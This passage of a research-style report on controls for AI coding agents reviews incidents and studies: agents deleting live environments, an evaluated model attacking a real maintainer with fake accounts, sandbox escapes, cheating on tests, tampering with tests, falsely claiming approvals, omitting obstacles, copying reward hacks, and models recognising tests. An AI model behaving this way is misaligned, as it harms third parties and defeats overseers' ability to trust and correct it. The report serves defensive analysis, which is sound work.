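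The cause was another token with more power than its job needed. AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025) explains that the system that builds the extension held an "inappropriately scoped" token for the repository. The attacker used this token to commit the code, and the release process included it automatically. A second AWS bulletin (2025) describes the underlying weakness. Under some settings, an automated build could run a change proposed by a stranger and expose the build's credentials.

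Here, a release was supposed to contain only code that an authorised developer had written and somebody had reviewed. The repository checked the token, which was valid, and the release process treeverything in the repository as approved. Each relied on the other to keep strangers out, much as the programmers at M.I.T. relied on their gateways. A build system usually needs to read code, and if this one's token had allowed only that, the repository would have rejected the commit. Requiring a second person to approve each release would have provided another chance to catch it.

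By AWS's account, no customer lost anything, because the malicious code contained a syntax error. According to *CVE-2025-8217* (2025), the public record of the vulnerability, the injected code ran when a user opened the extension, but the error prevented it from calling the agent. The error should not count as a control, because nobody had put it there to enforce anything and the attacker could have found it with one test. The extension had nearly one million installs in total, but it is unclear how many were of version 1.84.0.

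If the call had worked, the prompt would have reached an agent on the user's machine and would have appeared to come from the user's own software. The remaining protections would have been a refusal by the model, any approval the harness required, and the limits on the user's cloud credentials. The incident doesn't show whether these would have worked, because the attack failed before reaching them.

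AWS revoked the token, removed the code and withdrew the release, which closed one attack route. In January 2026 AWS reported another misconfigured build, which researchers had shown could be exploited. This time AWS audited all its other open-source repositories for the same fault and found no sign that anyone else had exploited it. The wider audit is closer to a CAST analysis because AWS looked for the condition that allowed the incident, not only the token the attacker used.

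### Kiro and the dispute over blame

The least settled of the five incidents also took place at Amazon. The Financial Times, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, reported that engineers at Amazon Web Services let Kiro, the company's AI coding tool, make changes to a live system in mid-December 2025. Kiro reportedly decided to "delete and recreate the environment", and customers could not use the system for 13 hours. This account relies on Reuters' summary of the report in The Standard.

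Amazon disputes much of this. It confirms a disruption in December but describes it as brief and very limited. Amazon says the disruption affected only AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their spending, in one of 39 regions, and that no customer contacted the company about it. It attributes the event to "user error", specifically a misconfigured role (a set of access permissions). It also calls the newspaper's report of a second event affecting AWS "entirely false".

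The two accounts agree more than the dispute suggests. Amazon's statement does not say how long the disruption lasted or deny that Kiro deleted the environment. According to Gizmodo, the company told the newspaper that it was a "coincidence that AI tools were involved", acknowledging that they were. Briefly's *Amazon blames human employees for an AI coding agent's mistake* reports that Kiro's changes normally need sign-off from two people, but here the agent had its operator's permissions, which were broader than anyone expected. On these facts, the constraint was that no agent may change a live system without two people's consent. A sign-off process existed to enforce this, but the operator's permissions let the agent bypass it.

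Amazon attributes the outage to permissions rather than the AI, arguing that the same role could have caused it with any tool or none. The argument is serious because a person with that role could have deleted the environment by hand, and narrowing the role would stop either a person or an agent. The role is also the part of the system that engineers can inspect and correct the same day. Masad took much the same view of Replit's deletion, treating it as something the platform should have made impossible.

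The case against the AI is that people routinely hold broad permissions and seldom use them to delete a working system. A company relies on its engineers' judgement as well as on their permissions. If an agent replaces that judgement with something worse, it has contributed to the accident even if the permissions were also wrong. Crane makes a version of this argument about PocketOS, which was paying for one of the most capable models available and had given it explicit safety rules.

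Amazon's argument shows that a person could have caused the outage, but not that a person would have done so as often. Suppose an engineer with such a role wrongly deletes a live environment once in 10,000 changes, and an agent does so once in 2,000. At 20 changes a day, the company can expect one such deletion every 500 days with engineers and every 100 days with agents. If agents work faster and make 100 changes a day, it can expect one every 20 days. A role whose risk was acceptable for years can therefore become too risky even if nobody changes its permissions. Removing the permission to delete would prevent the accident in all three cases.

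STAMP can account for all of this because it does not require a single cause. Kiro's command was an unsafe control action. The role was an enforcement point with the wrong setting, and whoever configured it had a mistaken process model of what it allowed. Correcting any one of these would probably have prevented the outage. At PocketOS, correcting the agent's decision, the stored token or the API's lack of a delay would probably have prevented the accident too. "The AI did it" and "the permissions were wrong" are both findings about the same control structure, and an investigator who stops at either will leave an uncorrected problem that could contribute to another accident.

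Companies have reasons to stop an incident analysis early. Amazon sells Kiro, so an explanation that blames a setting is convenient for it. A post about two vendors' failures is likewise convenient for a founder whose own machine held the token. Railway was more forthcoming about its own part, and Tom's Hardware read Railway's post as admitting some fault. CAST is not a method for deciding who should pay for the damage. Courts and contracts have to settle that separately, and the party that pays may not be the one best placed to prevent a repetition.

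Amazon blamed one wrong setting, but its remedy went beyond correcting it, which suggests that the setting was not the whole problem. The company introduced mandatory peer review for production access, along with other safeguards that it does not describe. Under peer review, a second person checks an engineer's access before it is granted, whichever tool the engineer then uses. This will help as long as the reviewer can tell what a role allows, which the people involved in December had misjudged.

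The table summarizes the five incidents. "Ineffective" means a control existed but did not prevent or limit the harm, and "not reached" means the incident never tested that layer. Every control marked "effective" worked after the damage or the attack had begun. However, deletions that a control blocks are rarely reported, so the table cannot show how often each layer succeeds.

| Incident | Model | Harness | Service | Pipeline | Organisation |
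|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replit, July 2025 | Ineffective: instruction to freeze | Absent: a mode that enforced the freeze | Absent: separation of development from production. Effective: rollback | Not reached | Ineffective: the user's oversight, which relied on the agent's reports |
| Amazon Q, July 2025 | Not reached | Not reached | Ineffective: limits on the repository token | Ineffective: release process, which included the code automatically | Effective after six days: withdrawal of the release |
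| Kiro, December 2025 (partly disputed) | Unknown | Ineffective: Kiro's default request for authorisation, as Particle.news' *AWS Rebuts Report That AI Agent Kiro Caused 13-Hour Outage* describes it | Ineffective: access role | Ineffective: sign-off by two people | Absent: mandatory peer review for production access |
| PocketOS, April 2026 | Ineffective: rules against guessing and destructive commands | Ineffective: Cursor's guardrails | Ineffective: limits on the token. Absent: delay on deletions through the API. Effective: offsite backups | Not reached | Absent: a check of what stored tokens could do |
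| 48,000 files, September 2026 | Ineffective: instruction to leave the originals alone | Absent: built-in sandbox for native Windows | Absent: current copy in a remote repository | Not reached | Absent: a routine for backups off the machine |

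## Tests of controls in the model and the harness

Unlike collections of incidents, tests can show how often a control works. Researchers give an agent the same tasks many times and count the runs in which it breaks a rule, then change one control and repeat the test. But the resulting rates apply only to the tasks the researchers chose, and they often choose tasks that invite rule-breaking. Some models also recognise when they are being tested and may then behave differently.

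### The same tasks with different models

The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, from the safety-testing company Gray Swan, measures how often 20 models cheat on ordinary tasks when run as agents. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring program, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In early December 2026, the share of runs in which a model cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*).

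In one scenario, an agent had to free up space in a build cache, a store of compiled files that several teams share. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting this. As with the online shop's discount table, the request was reasonable but somebody else still needed the data. A cache that let only a file's owner delete it would have blocked the deletion no matter which of the 20 models was running.

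Without such a rule, the amount of cheating depends on which model the company chooses. In 100 tasks as tempting as Gray Swan's, it could expect about one case of cheating with the best model and 63 with the worst. Upgrading to a newer model from the same developer can also make a large difference. Claude Opus 5 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1%. A company that switches models for speed or price may therefore strengthen or weaken a control without intending to.

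The test cannot reliably separate models that score a few points apart, because the confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2% to 7.8%. The ranking also depends on which constraint is tested. Google's newest Gemini models trailed OpenAI's and Anthropic's best on cheating but were among the strongest at resisting malicious instructions hidden in material they read. Gray Swan keeps its test items private so that they stay out of training data, but this makes it harder for a company to judge how closely the scenarios resemble its own work. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, although Faisal reports that it pays for the public ones itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy.

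### A test that reached real people

In July 2026, AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models. AISI ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models, asking each agent to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took such action in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) attributes nine of these to its model Claude Mythos 5, out of 43 runs with that model (21%). The other was one of 35 runs with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

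In the worst run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to an open-source project unrelated to the challenge and used fake accounts to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and AISI's investigations found no evidence of resulting harm.

Several settings outside the model contributed. AISI had given the agents internet access so that they could download tools, and had switched off the developers' cyber safeguards to measure the models' full abilities. In some runs, the task description wrongly ruled out the intended solution. The agents had no instruction against deceiving people, because earlier models had not seemed to need one. The runs also had no live monitor. The behaviour began on 25 July, and AISI's general security monitoring detected it on 28 July. Staff stopped the runs within about an hour.

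The sandbox kept the agents out of AISI's other systems, and no agent tried to break out of it. But it allowed open internet access, so it did not protect the maintainer. If AISI had limited the network to the addresses needed for downloading tools, the same decisions by Mythos 5 would probably not have affected anyone outside the test. The 21% rate was therefore measured in an unusually permissive setting. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Identities* (2026) reports that Anthropic said the safeguards on its released model Fable 5 would have flagged the behaviour immediately.

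Both organisations accept that the settings and the model each contributed. AISI (2026) concluded that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the model behaves as expected. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributes a series of incidents to a failure of operational security and to its models' biased reasoning and willingness to do harm for the sake of a narrow task.

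### Correct information, wrong decision

Mythos 5 had referred to the people it attacked as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. If it attacked them because it mistakenly believed they were, correcting its process model should have stopped it. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this at AISI in replays where a simulator answered every tool call, so no action could reach the internet (*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*).

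They stopped the original run just before the model submitted the malicious code. They then condensed the conversation into a summary, as a harness does when a conversation grows too long, and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test. They gave the model each version of the summary and either let it continue or asked it directly whether an attack would be acceptable.

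With about four additions, Mythos 5 answered more often than not that an attack would harm real people and was out of scope. But when the researchers let it continue, it attacked in every sample, even with all 16 additions. This failure belongs to the first class in Thomas's classification of loss scenarios, where a controller receives correct feedback and still decides wrongly, so better information from the harness would not have been enough.

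An explicit prohibition helped much more. When the researchers also added a section telling the model not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples (12%), though with so few samples the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 4% to 30%. Järviniemi and colleagues point out that such a limit would usually come from the system prompt or the user. The model might follow it more reliably there than in a summary of its own work.

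Anthropic's replays, as Bot Mutiny reports them, seem at first to contradict AISI's. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays from early points, but in only 13% when Anthropic edited the model's earlier reasoning to mention possible harm to real people. A similar correction made little difference in replays that started once the attack was under way. The model stopped by itself in 2% of these, and in 5% when the transcript showed that the developers were real.

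Anthropic suggests that the model builds up a kind of "momentum". This could explain the disagreement, because AISI's replays began when the model was about to submit the code. But one organisation edited the model's reasoning and the other edited a summary, so timing may not be the whole explanation. A harness designer could reasonably put facts about scope at the start of a task and expect little from a reminder five hours later.

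A separate check might also help, because a model's actions do not always match its answers. Six of the seven models AISI tested this way sometimes attacked in circumstances where they answered yes when asked whether an attack would harm real people. A harness could put that question in a separate call and block the action if the answer was yes, so that the decision would no longer depend on the model doing the task.

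The separate check should not rely on the working model's explanations. Mythos 5 sometimes inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the repository contained a CLAUDE.md file, which any human user of Claude Code might have. Järviniemi and colleagues identified 15 types of clearly invalid argument in the models' answers, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated. A monitor that accepted such arguments could approve the attack. This risk supports Anthropic's decision to hide the working agent's messages from Claude Code's classifier.

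### What a rate of zero can mean

To measure how common the behaviour was, AISI built 100 simulated scenarios and tested eight models in them. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider and, for the runs in which it did not, the main reason found in its reasoning.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main reason for not attacking |
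|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 60% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-6 Astra | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8% | Practical barriers |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5 | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | Practical barriers |

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but for different reasons. GPT-5.5 mostly stopped because it could not find a workable attack, so its score may reflect limited ability more than restraint. A more capable model or an easier target could produce a different result. OpenAI's next two models in the table did attempt deliveries.

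The zero for Opus 5.5 is also hard to interpret because Anthropic's newer models often suspected that they were being tested for alignment, meaning whether a model acts as people intend. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore cannot tell how much of the improvement comes from better behaviour and how much from recognising the test.

Recognizing a test can also raise a model's measured rate of misbehavior. GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated. It might have been more careful on the real internet, where its actions could hurt someone, although the attacks went beyond its instructions in either case.

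Network rules and database permissions work the same way whether or not the model thinks it is being tested. For example, a database rejects an unauthorised deletion in either case. A test of these controls can still miss a way around them that the agent would find in real use.

### Instructions that the harness supplies

*Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) describes two OpenAI tests in which the new models failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file, more often than GPT-6 Astra did. OpenAI reported that adding instructions in Codex, its harness, substantially reduced these omissions.

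This gain matters because the agent's closing message is part of the feedback the developer gets. Suppose the online shop's agent cannot find the sample data for a migration and skips the trial run. If the agent reports that it skipped the run, the developer can supply the data, but if it says only that the migration is ready, the developer may release it untested. A harness developer can add such an instruction in an afternoon, and it reaches every user without anyone retraining the model.

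An instruction to report obstacles in the closing message belongs to the model layer. It changes how often the developer learns about obstacles but does not guarantee it, because the harness still delivers the message when the model leaves an obstacle out. The harness could enforce reporting by listing failed commands from its own log beneath the agent's message. The list would include many errors that the agent had already fixed and miss any obstacle that produced no error, but it would appear every time.

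In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) measured how stricter instructions affected cheating. Each of 22 models attempted 23 cybersecurity tasks once under each of three sets of instructions, for a total of 1,518 runs. Models cheated in 33.0% of runs when they had no instruction against cheating, and in 8.5% under the strictest instructions, which listed forbidden behaviour and warned that cheating meant automatic failure.

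That is a reduction of about 74%, with almost no downside. But eight models passed some tasks by cheating even under the strictest instructions, and four cheated more than before. Each model had only 23 runs under each version, so some of those four increases could be chance. The cheating also shifted from looking up published solutions towards probing the test's own infrastructure. Cutting off the internet would have enforced one of the instructions, but models could still have probed the infrastructure.

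Models sometimes break rules they understand. In a separate study in July 2026, AISI found cheating in all of its evaluations of cyber ability. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* describes GPT-5.6 Sol raising concerns about prohibited actions and then carrying them out. Claude Mythos Preview also recognised the rules but made exceptions for itself. AISI used a language model to look for cheating and warns that it may have missed some, so the true rates could be higher than measured.

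### Permission prompts and approval classifiers

A permission prompt is an enforced control in the sense that the harness holds the command until somebody answers, but the protection it provides depends on the answer. Anthropic's engineers reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approve 93% of permission prompts. This rate alone does not show carelessness, since most commands are harmless and deserve approval.

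Anthropic's later study of paid testers is more informative because every tester received one clearly dangerous command. Only 14% blocked it. That is only about twice the rate at which Claude Code's ordinary users refuse prompts in general (about 7%). The comparison is rough because people may take less care in a paid study than with their own company's data, or more care when they know that someone is studying them.

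The automatic classifier missed 11% of those same commands and 17% of the 52 overreaching actions in Anthropic's March evaluation. Because the second rate is based on only 52 actions, the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The two rates also measure different abilities, since the testers' commands were dangerous in themselves, while judging many of the 52 actions required knowing what the user had agreed to.

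False blocks are much rarer than misses. In the March evaluation, the classifier wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary tool calls. Even this low rate matters because ordinary calls vastly outnumber dangerous ones. Suppose an agent makes 10,000 calls, 10 of them dangerous. At a miss rate of 17%, the classifier would stop about 8 of the dangerous calls and let about 2 through. It would also block about 40 harmless calls, so about five out of every six blocks would be mistakes.

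Blocking a harmless call by mistake matters little if the agent can find a permitted way to continue, but a developer who has to review every blocked call will mostly see harmless ones. A company could reduce false blocks by making the classifier less strict, but the classifier would then miss more of the dangerous actions.

The automatic mode's perfect score in Trajectory Labs' tests is weaker evidence for the classifier than it seems, because the models alone let through fewer than one attack in 720 on average, which left the harness almost nothing to stop. A perfect score over 720 attempts is also compatible with a true attack success rate of up to about 0.4%.

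Researchers can measure what a harness control adds only if the agent tries to break the rule. In *What recent agent incidents and our own experiment show*, Dang told five models to cheat and then checked their tool calls against one fixed policy, which reduced successful cheating by roughly 79%. A vendor ran this experiment on tasks it chose, but the design tests the control directly.

The figure isn't directly comparable to the similar 74% that Kouremetis obtained with instructions alone, because Kouremetis told models to behave, whereas Dang told them to misbehave. Instructions against cheating would presumably have little effect on an agent already following someone else's instructions to cheat. A fixed policy still works in that situation, but it can block only what somebody has described in it. The rules that Doshi and colleagues derived with STPA have the same limit. Once somebody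 finds a gap in a fixed policy, they can close it for every later run.

### Sandboxes

Anthropic reported in October 2025 that sandboxing had cut permission prompts by 84% in its own use of Claude Code. With fewer decisions to make, developers might read the remaining prompts more carefully. The figure measures convenience, not how often the sandbox stopped something harmful.

Sandbox failures have been discovered mostly through incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during evaluations. A misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet, although their instructions said they were in a simulation without internet access.

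Here the failed control was outside the model, and the instructions made its failure more dangerous by giving the model false information. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts of runs in which it thought a model could have reached the internet. That search missed a group of runs with internet access. The fourth incident occurred in that group and went unnoticed from January until August.

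A wider search of roughly 481 million transcripts found no other incident of similar or greater severity, so such incidents seem to be very rare. But a misconfigured sandbox can stay that way for months if no agent misuses it. A scheduled attempt to reach an outside address from inside the sandbox would reveal the fault much sooner. This is the same kind of check as the online shop's regular attempt to write to production with the agent's credential.

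An agent may also escape its sandbox. In July 2026, a group of OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke out of a sandbox that was supposed to be offline and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The agents were looking for the answers to the test, according to InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026). Faisal reports that about 1,200 agents that should have been isolated from one another exchanged more than 70,000 messages.

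Those agents were working on hacking tasks, which gave them practice and a motive that an agent renaming a function would not have, so the incident is not a basis for estimating how often the same thing would happen in ordinary coding. But it shows that a company with very capable agents should not rely on the sandbox alone to prevent an irreversible loss.

Even an intact sandbox may reveal more than its owner expects. In April 2026, AISI placed an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox on its research platform. Despite AISI's initial countermeasures, the agent identified the organisation by name, inferred who one of its operators was and reconstructed a timeline of some of its research. A coding agent could similarly find a forgotten password by reading what is already in the sandbox. If the sandbox also allows connections to the service that accepts the password, the agent can use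 it without breaking out. The company therefore has to check what it puts into the sandbox as well as what the sandbox blocks, and limit what each credential can do if an agent finds it.

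## Evidence on code review, automated checks and company monitoring

Permission rules and sandboxes constrain an agent while it works. Code review and automated tests then check the changes it proposes, and company monitoring often happens after that. Researchers have studied review the most of these controls because GitHub's records of open-source pull requests are public.

### How much review agents' code receives

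Maintainers of open-source projects merge most pull requests written by coding agents. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (Watanabe, Li and colleagues, 2025) followed 567 pull requests written with Claude Code in 157 projects. Maintainers merged 83.8% of them, and made no further changes to 54.9% of those they merged. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (Mazloomzadeh, Morovati and Khomh, 2026) examined 9,428 pull requests from five agents in Python projects and found that 77% were merged. The share ranged from 38% for Devin to 90% for OpenAI's Codex, though developers may give these agents different kinds of work.

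A high acceptance rate could mean that the code is good or that the review is light. In *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026) read through 717 pull requests. In 79.1% of the 364 merged ones, they found no sign that a reviewer had asked for a revision or corrected the code. When reviewers did step in, they commonly dealt with missing tests, build settings or project conventions. Rejections are just as hard to interpret. Only 35.7% of the 353 rejected pull requests contained a clear failure by the agent, while 31.2% were rejected for reasons such as duplicating other work, and the rest had no visible explanation.

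Many agent pull requests have no record of human review. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (2026) covers 33,596 agent pull requests in popular projects. About 61% had no recorded review, 23% had reviews only from other agents, and 16% had some human participation. Maintainers can read a change without leaving a comment, so the 84% without recorded human participation is an upper limit on the share that nobody read.

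Merge times suggest the same for at least one kind of work. Among pull requests that were meant to make programs faster and that maintainers accepted, *How Do Agents Perform Code Optimization?* (2025) reports a median time to merge of 0.03 hours (less than two minutes) for agents' work and 2.65 hours for people's. For half of the agents' accepted pull requests, then, either a developer had examined the code before opening the pull request or nobody examined it with much care. Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found a much smaller difference in merge times across all kinds of work.

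These projects mostly show what happens when maintainers can decide how much to review. A company that requires a second person's approval would have a record of that approval for every merge, but the record would not show how carefully the person read the code. Reviewers' time is limited, and *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) quotes a practitioner who describes generating code 10 to 25 times faster without a matching increase in review capacity. This is the pressure behind the correlated control drift that Carlucci and colleagues predicted.

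Careful reviewers can still contribute knowledge that an agent lacks. Farrag (2026), in *Reviewing Beyond the Change*, examined 92,042 comments on agents' pull requests and found that at least 6.5% named something that already existed elsewhere in the repository. In one case, a reviewer pointed an agent to a more commonly used function in a file it had not changed. An automated test would probably have accepted the agent's choice, because it also worked.

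### Defects found after merging

Studies disagree about whether agents' code causes more problems after it is merged than human code does. Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026), in *Who Finishes the Job?*, looked for later pull requests that fixed something an earlier one had introduced. Within 30 days, 3.68% of 2,012 agent merges had received such a fix, compared with 2.34% of 4,063 human merges. In the same repositories, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agent merges (95% confidence interval 1.10 to 2.39).

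Mazloomzadeh and colleagues found no such disadvantage. They took 2,275 merged pull requests from each group and traced later bug fixes back to the commits that introduced the faulty lines. Agents' pull requests were less likely to contain such a commit, but the difference was negligible. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from over 60 million bug-fix commits. When people fixed a bug, an agent had made the previous change to the file less often than expected by chance.

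The larger studies rely on automatic matching, which can easily link unrelated changes. In Takerngsaksiri and colleagues' data, 22.9% of agent merges had a possible fix that touched the same file, but only 4.5% had one that passed verification. Their comparison is more precise about what counts as a fix, but it covers only 74 agent merges and 95 human ones. Maintainers may also look harder for faults in code they know an agent wrote. This study and that of Mazloomzadeh and colleagues both use AIDev, a public dataset of agents' pull requests, and cover work from 2025 or earlier, so neither measures the agents of late 2026.

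These rates count a misspelt label the same as a missing access check. Cynthia, Muttakin and Roy (2026), in *Beyond Bug Fixes*, ran an automatic code checker on 1,210 merged pull requests in which agents had fixed bugs. Most of the new problems were poor structure; bugs were less common but often severe. A company that counts only fixes could therefore miss the few defects that matter most.

### Whether an agent's explanation sways reviewers

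Carlucci and colleagues also predicted that reviewers who read an agent's explanation would tend to confirm it. To test this directly, researchers could give two groups of reviewers the same faulty change, show only one group the agent's explanation, and compare how many in each group found the fault.

The closest experiment with people tested labels rather than arguments. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized* (2026), each participant reviewed four pieces of code, some with planted bugs. The researchers randomly labelled each piece as the work of a junior or a very senior developer, and as written with or without AI. The seniority label biased the ratings, but the AI label did not. So reviewers can be swayed by information that changes nothing in the code, although a job title is a different kind of influence from an argument that a permission check is redundant.

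Other evidence on human reviewers is indirect. *How AI Coding Agents Communicate* (2026) found that maintainers responded faster to agents' pull requests with better-structured descriptions. Clear descriptions may help people understand the code, or they may be more common on easier tasks. In *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), a survey of 239 practitioners, respondents said they gave more weight to independent reasoning than to tests or explanations before approving an AI-written change. But people are poor at recognizing their own biases, and the survey did not observe any reviews. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) still listed controlled studies of reviewers' reliance on automation as future work in October 2026.

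Experiments on AI reviewers provide more direct evidence. *When AI Agrees Too Much* (2026) reports that the way a pull request is framed can lead an AI reviewer to miss known vulnerabilities. In *Groundability, Not Scale Alone* (2026), a small language model judged the same faulty patch with different supporting information. The patch was supposed to accept only true and false, but it also accepted the number 1 because Python treats 1 as equal to true. The model accepted the patch in all five votes when given only the task and the patch, and correctly rejected it in all five when given a set of automatic warnings. But with such warnings it also rejected 75.5% of acceptable patches, so its correct rejection of this one does not show good judgement.

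Running the patch with the number 1 would have answered the question. A company can reduce its reliance on explanations by having the pipeline run the code and show the reviewer the results, as long as the agent does not control how the pipeline produces those results.

### What a test suite, a protected branch and a staged rollout can enforce

A test suite runs a program on chosen inputs and compares the results with the expected results. For the online shop, a test might place two orders and check that they receive different order numbers. The test can detect violations only in the situations it covers, and it only reports them. To enforce the rule, the shop also needs a mechanism that rejects any change that fails the test.

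A protected branch can enforce the rule "never push to main", which an agent could ignore if it were only a written instruction. The service that hosts the repository rejects direct changes to the branch and allows a merge only if certain conditions hold, such as passing tests and a second person's approval. This works as long as the agent's account cannot change the setting or give the required approval.

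Agents sometimes ignore such limits in ordinary use. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found two kinds of severe misconduct, each in around 2% of sessions. The cases included agents that merged changes without authorisation and agents that falsely claimed another agent had approved their work. A protected branch would block the unauthorised merges. It would also make the false claims harmless if the hosting service checked for the approval instead of relying on the agent's claim.

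A staged rollout limits how many people a faulty release can affect. Suppose the shop has 24,000 customers a day, spread evenly, and a change breaks its checkout. If the shop releases the change to everyone and takes an hour to notice, about 1,000 customers cannot pay. If it releases the change to 1% of customers first, about 10 cannot pay in that hour. The rollout has to stop automatically when errors rise, or somebody has to watch it. It also works only for faults that show up in the measurements, and a missing access check may produce no errors.

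Releasing a new version gradually does not protect shared data. If the shop gives the new version to 1% of its customers and it deletes a column from the orders table, the column is gone for everybody. A database migration therefore needs its own protection, such as a trial on a copy and a backup that someone has restored successfully.

All these checks apply only to changes that go through the repository. The command that dropped the discount table in the first example went straight to the database, so no merge gate could have stopped it.

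Some code also runs before it reaches the gate, because the pipeline has to execute a pull request to test it. After the attack on its Amazon Q extension, AWS found that this can expose the build's credentials. Other code never reaches the gate but can still do damage, such as a research script that deletes a dataset when somebody runs it. Carlucci and colleagues cite Anthropic's explanation that its AI-assisted review applies mainly to infrastructure code, because staff merge research code into the main codebase less consistently.

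The service layer can block direct changes to production by accepting changes only from the deployment system's account. If agents cannot obtain that account's credential, every change has to pass through the pipeline. The build machine that tests unapproved code needs a separate credential with no access to production. Without these restrictions, agents can bypass the merge gate, so making it stricter mainly protects the company from agents that already use it.

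### Tests that the agent can change

A test is not independent of the agent if the agent can edit it. An agent that cannot make its code pass could delete the failing test or change the expected answer. But agents also edit tests for good reasons, such as a developer's request for different behaviour, so a count of edited test files is weak evidence of cheating.

Agents write a lot of tests. *Are Coding Agents Generating Over-Mocked Tests?* (2026) found that 23% of agents' commits added or modified test files, compared with 13% of other commits. To separate additions from changes, *Testing with Coding Agents* (2026) compared pull requests of the same size among 114,134 merged in 391 Java repositories. Those that involved an agent had at least 50% higher odds of adding tests, 24% to 30% lower odds of modifying existing tests, and 23% to 49% lower odds of deleting them. This is reassuring,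 but the data exclude pull requests that maintainers rejected, some of which may have weakened tests.

*Markdown Is Not a Firewall* (2026) searched more directly for tampering and found little. It examined 504 steps of work by four coding agents, which edited test files in 445 of those steps because the task called for new tests. The agents removed 101 lines that stated an expected result, but they never marked a test to be skipped. No agent's version passed its own tests while failing the original ones. Tampering did occur in the study of 8,600 sessions, where some agents reasoned that they should not disable tests and then disabled them.

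An agent can also write a weak test without changing an existing one. Among commits that changed tests, 36% of agents' commits added mocks, compared with 26% of other commits. A mock is a stand-in for a real component. The shop's tests might replace the payment service with a mock that always returns "paid", which is faster and cheaper than making real payments. But if the real service has changed its response format, the tests will still pass even though customers can't pay.

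The shop could let agents add tests freely and require a person's approval to change or remove an existing one. Agents removed expected results in at most 101 of the 504 steps, or one in five, so this approval rule would take much less of reviewers' time than checking every edited test file. The pipeline can also run the original tests against the new code and report any that fail. Adding a few tests that the agent cannot read would make it harder for the agent to write code that merely produces the expected answers. Someone other than the agent has to maintain all these tests, because a protected test that is wrong will block correct work.

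### What other agents learn from a rejected change

In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test expected the wrong answer, so correct code always failed that test. Vaid told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task, and forbade them to write code to satisfy particular tests. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway.

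When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' earlier submissions, which were labelled "accepted" if they had passed the visible tests. Of the agents that saw an accepted submission that cheated, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest submissions.

Rejection reduced the copying but did not stop it. When Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the cheater, the share of agents that copied the cheat fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read each submission and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw a cheat in the record, nearly always labelled "rejected", 59 (34%) cheated themselves, about five times the rate among agents working alone.

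The reviewer stopped almost every cheat it examined, but the rejected code stayed in the record, where other agents saw a way to pass the test. The same can happen in a company's repository if agents read closed pull requests or abandoned branches. Removing rejected work from what agents can read might help, but Vaid leaves this for future research.

Two other measures did reduce cheating. A warning from an honest agent in the team's chat worked well if the cheat had no label, with 20% of agents cheating afterwards, but 82% still cheated if the record already marked it as accepted. Giving a new problem to a new agent also helped. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat went on to cheat on a new problem in the same conversation 70% of the time, compared with 39% for new agents that received only the earlier agent's notes and 32% for agents that had never seen the cheat.

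These rates come from tasks where honest code could not pass, so they would probably be much lower in a repository with sound tests. One OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, also accounts for about 80% of the agents. Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat, and never cheated. A company could therefore reduce the problem by choosing a different model, but it would still need to correct the test, because otherwise the pipeline would accept only work from agents that cheated.

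### What company monitoring can prevent

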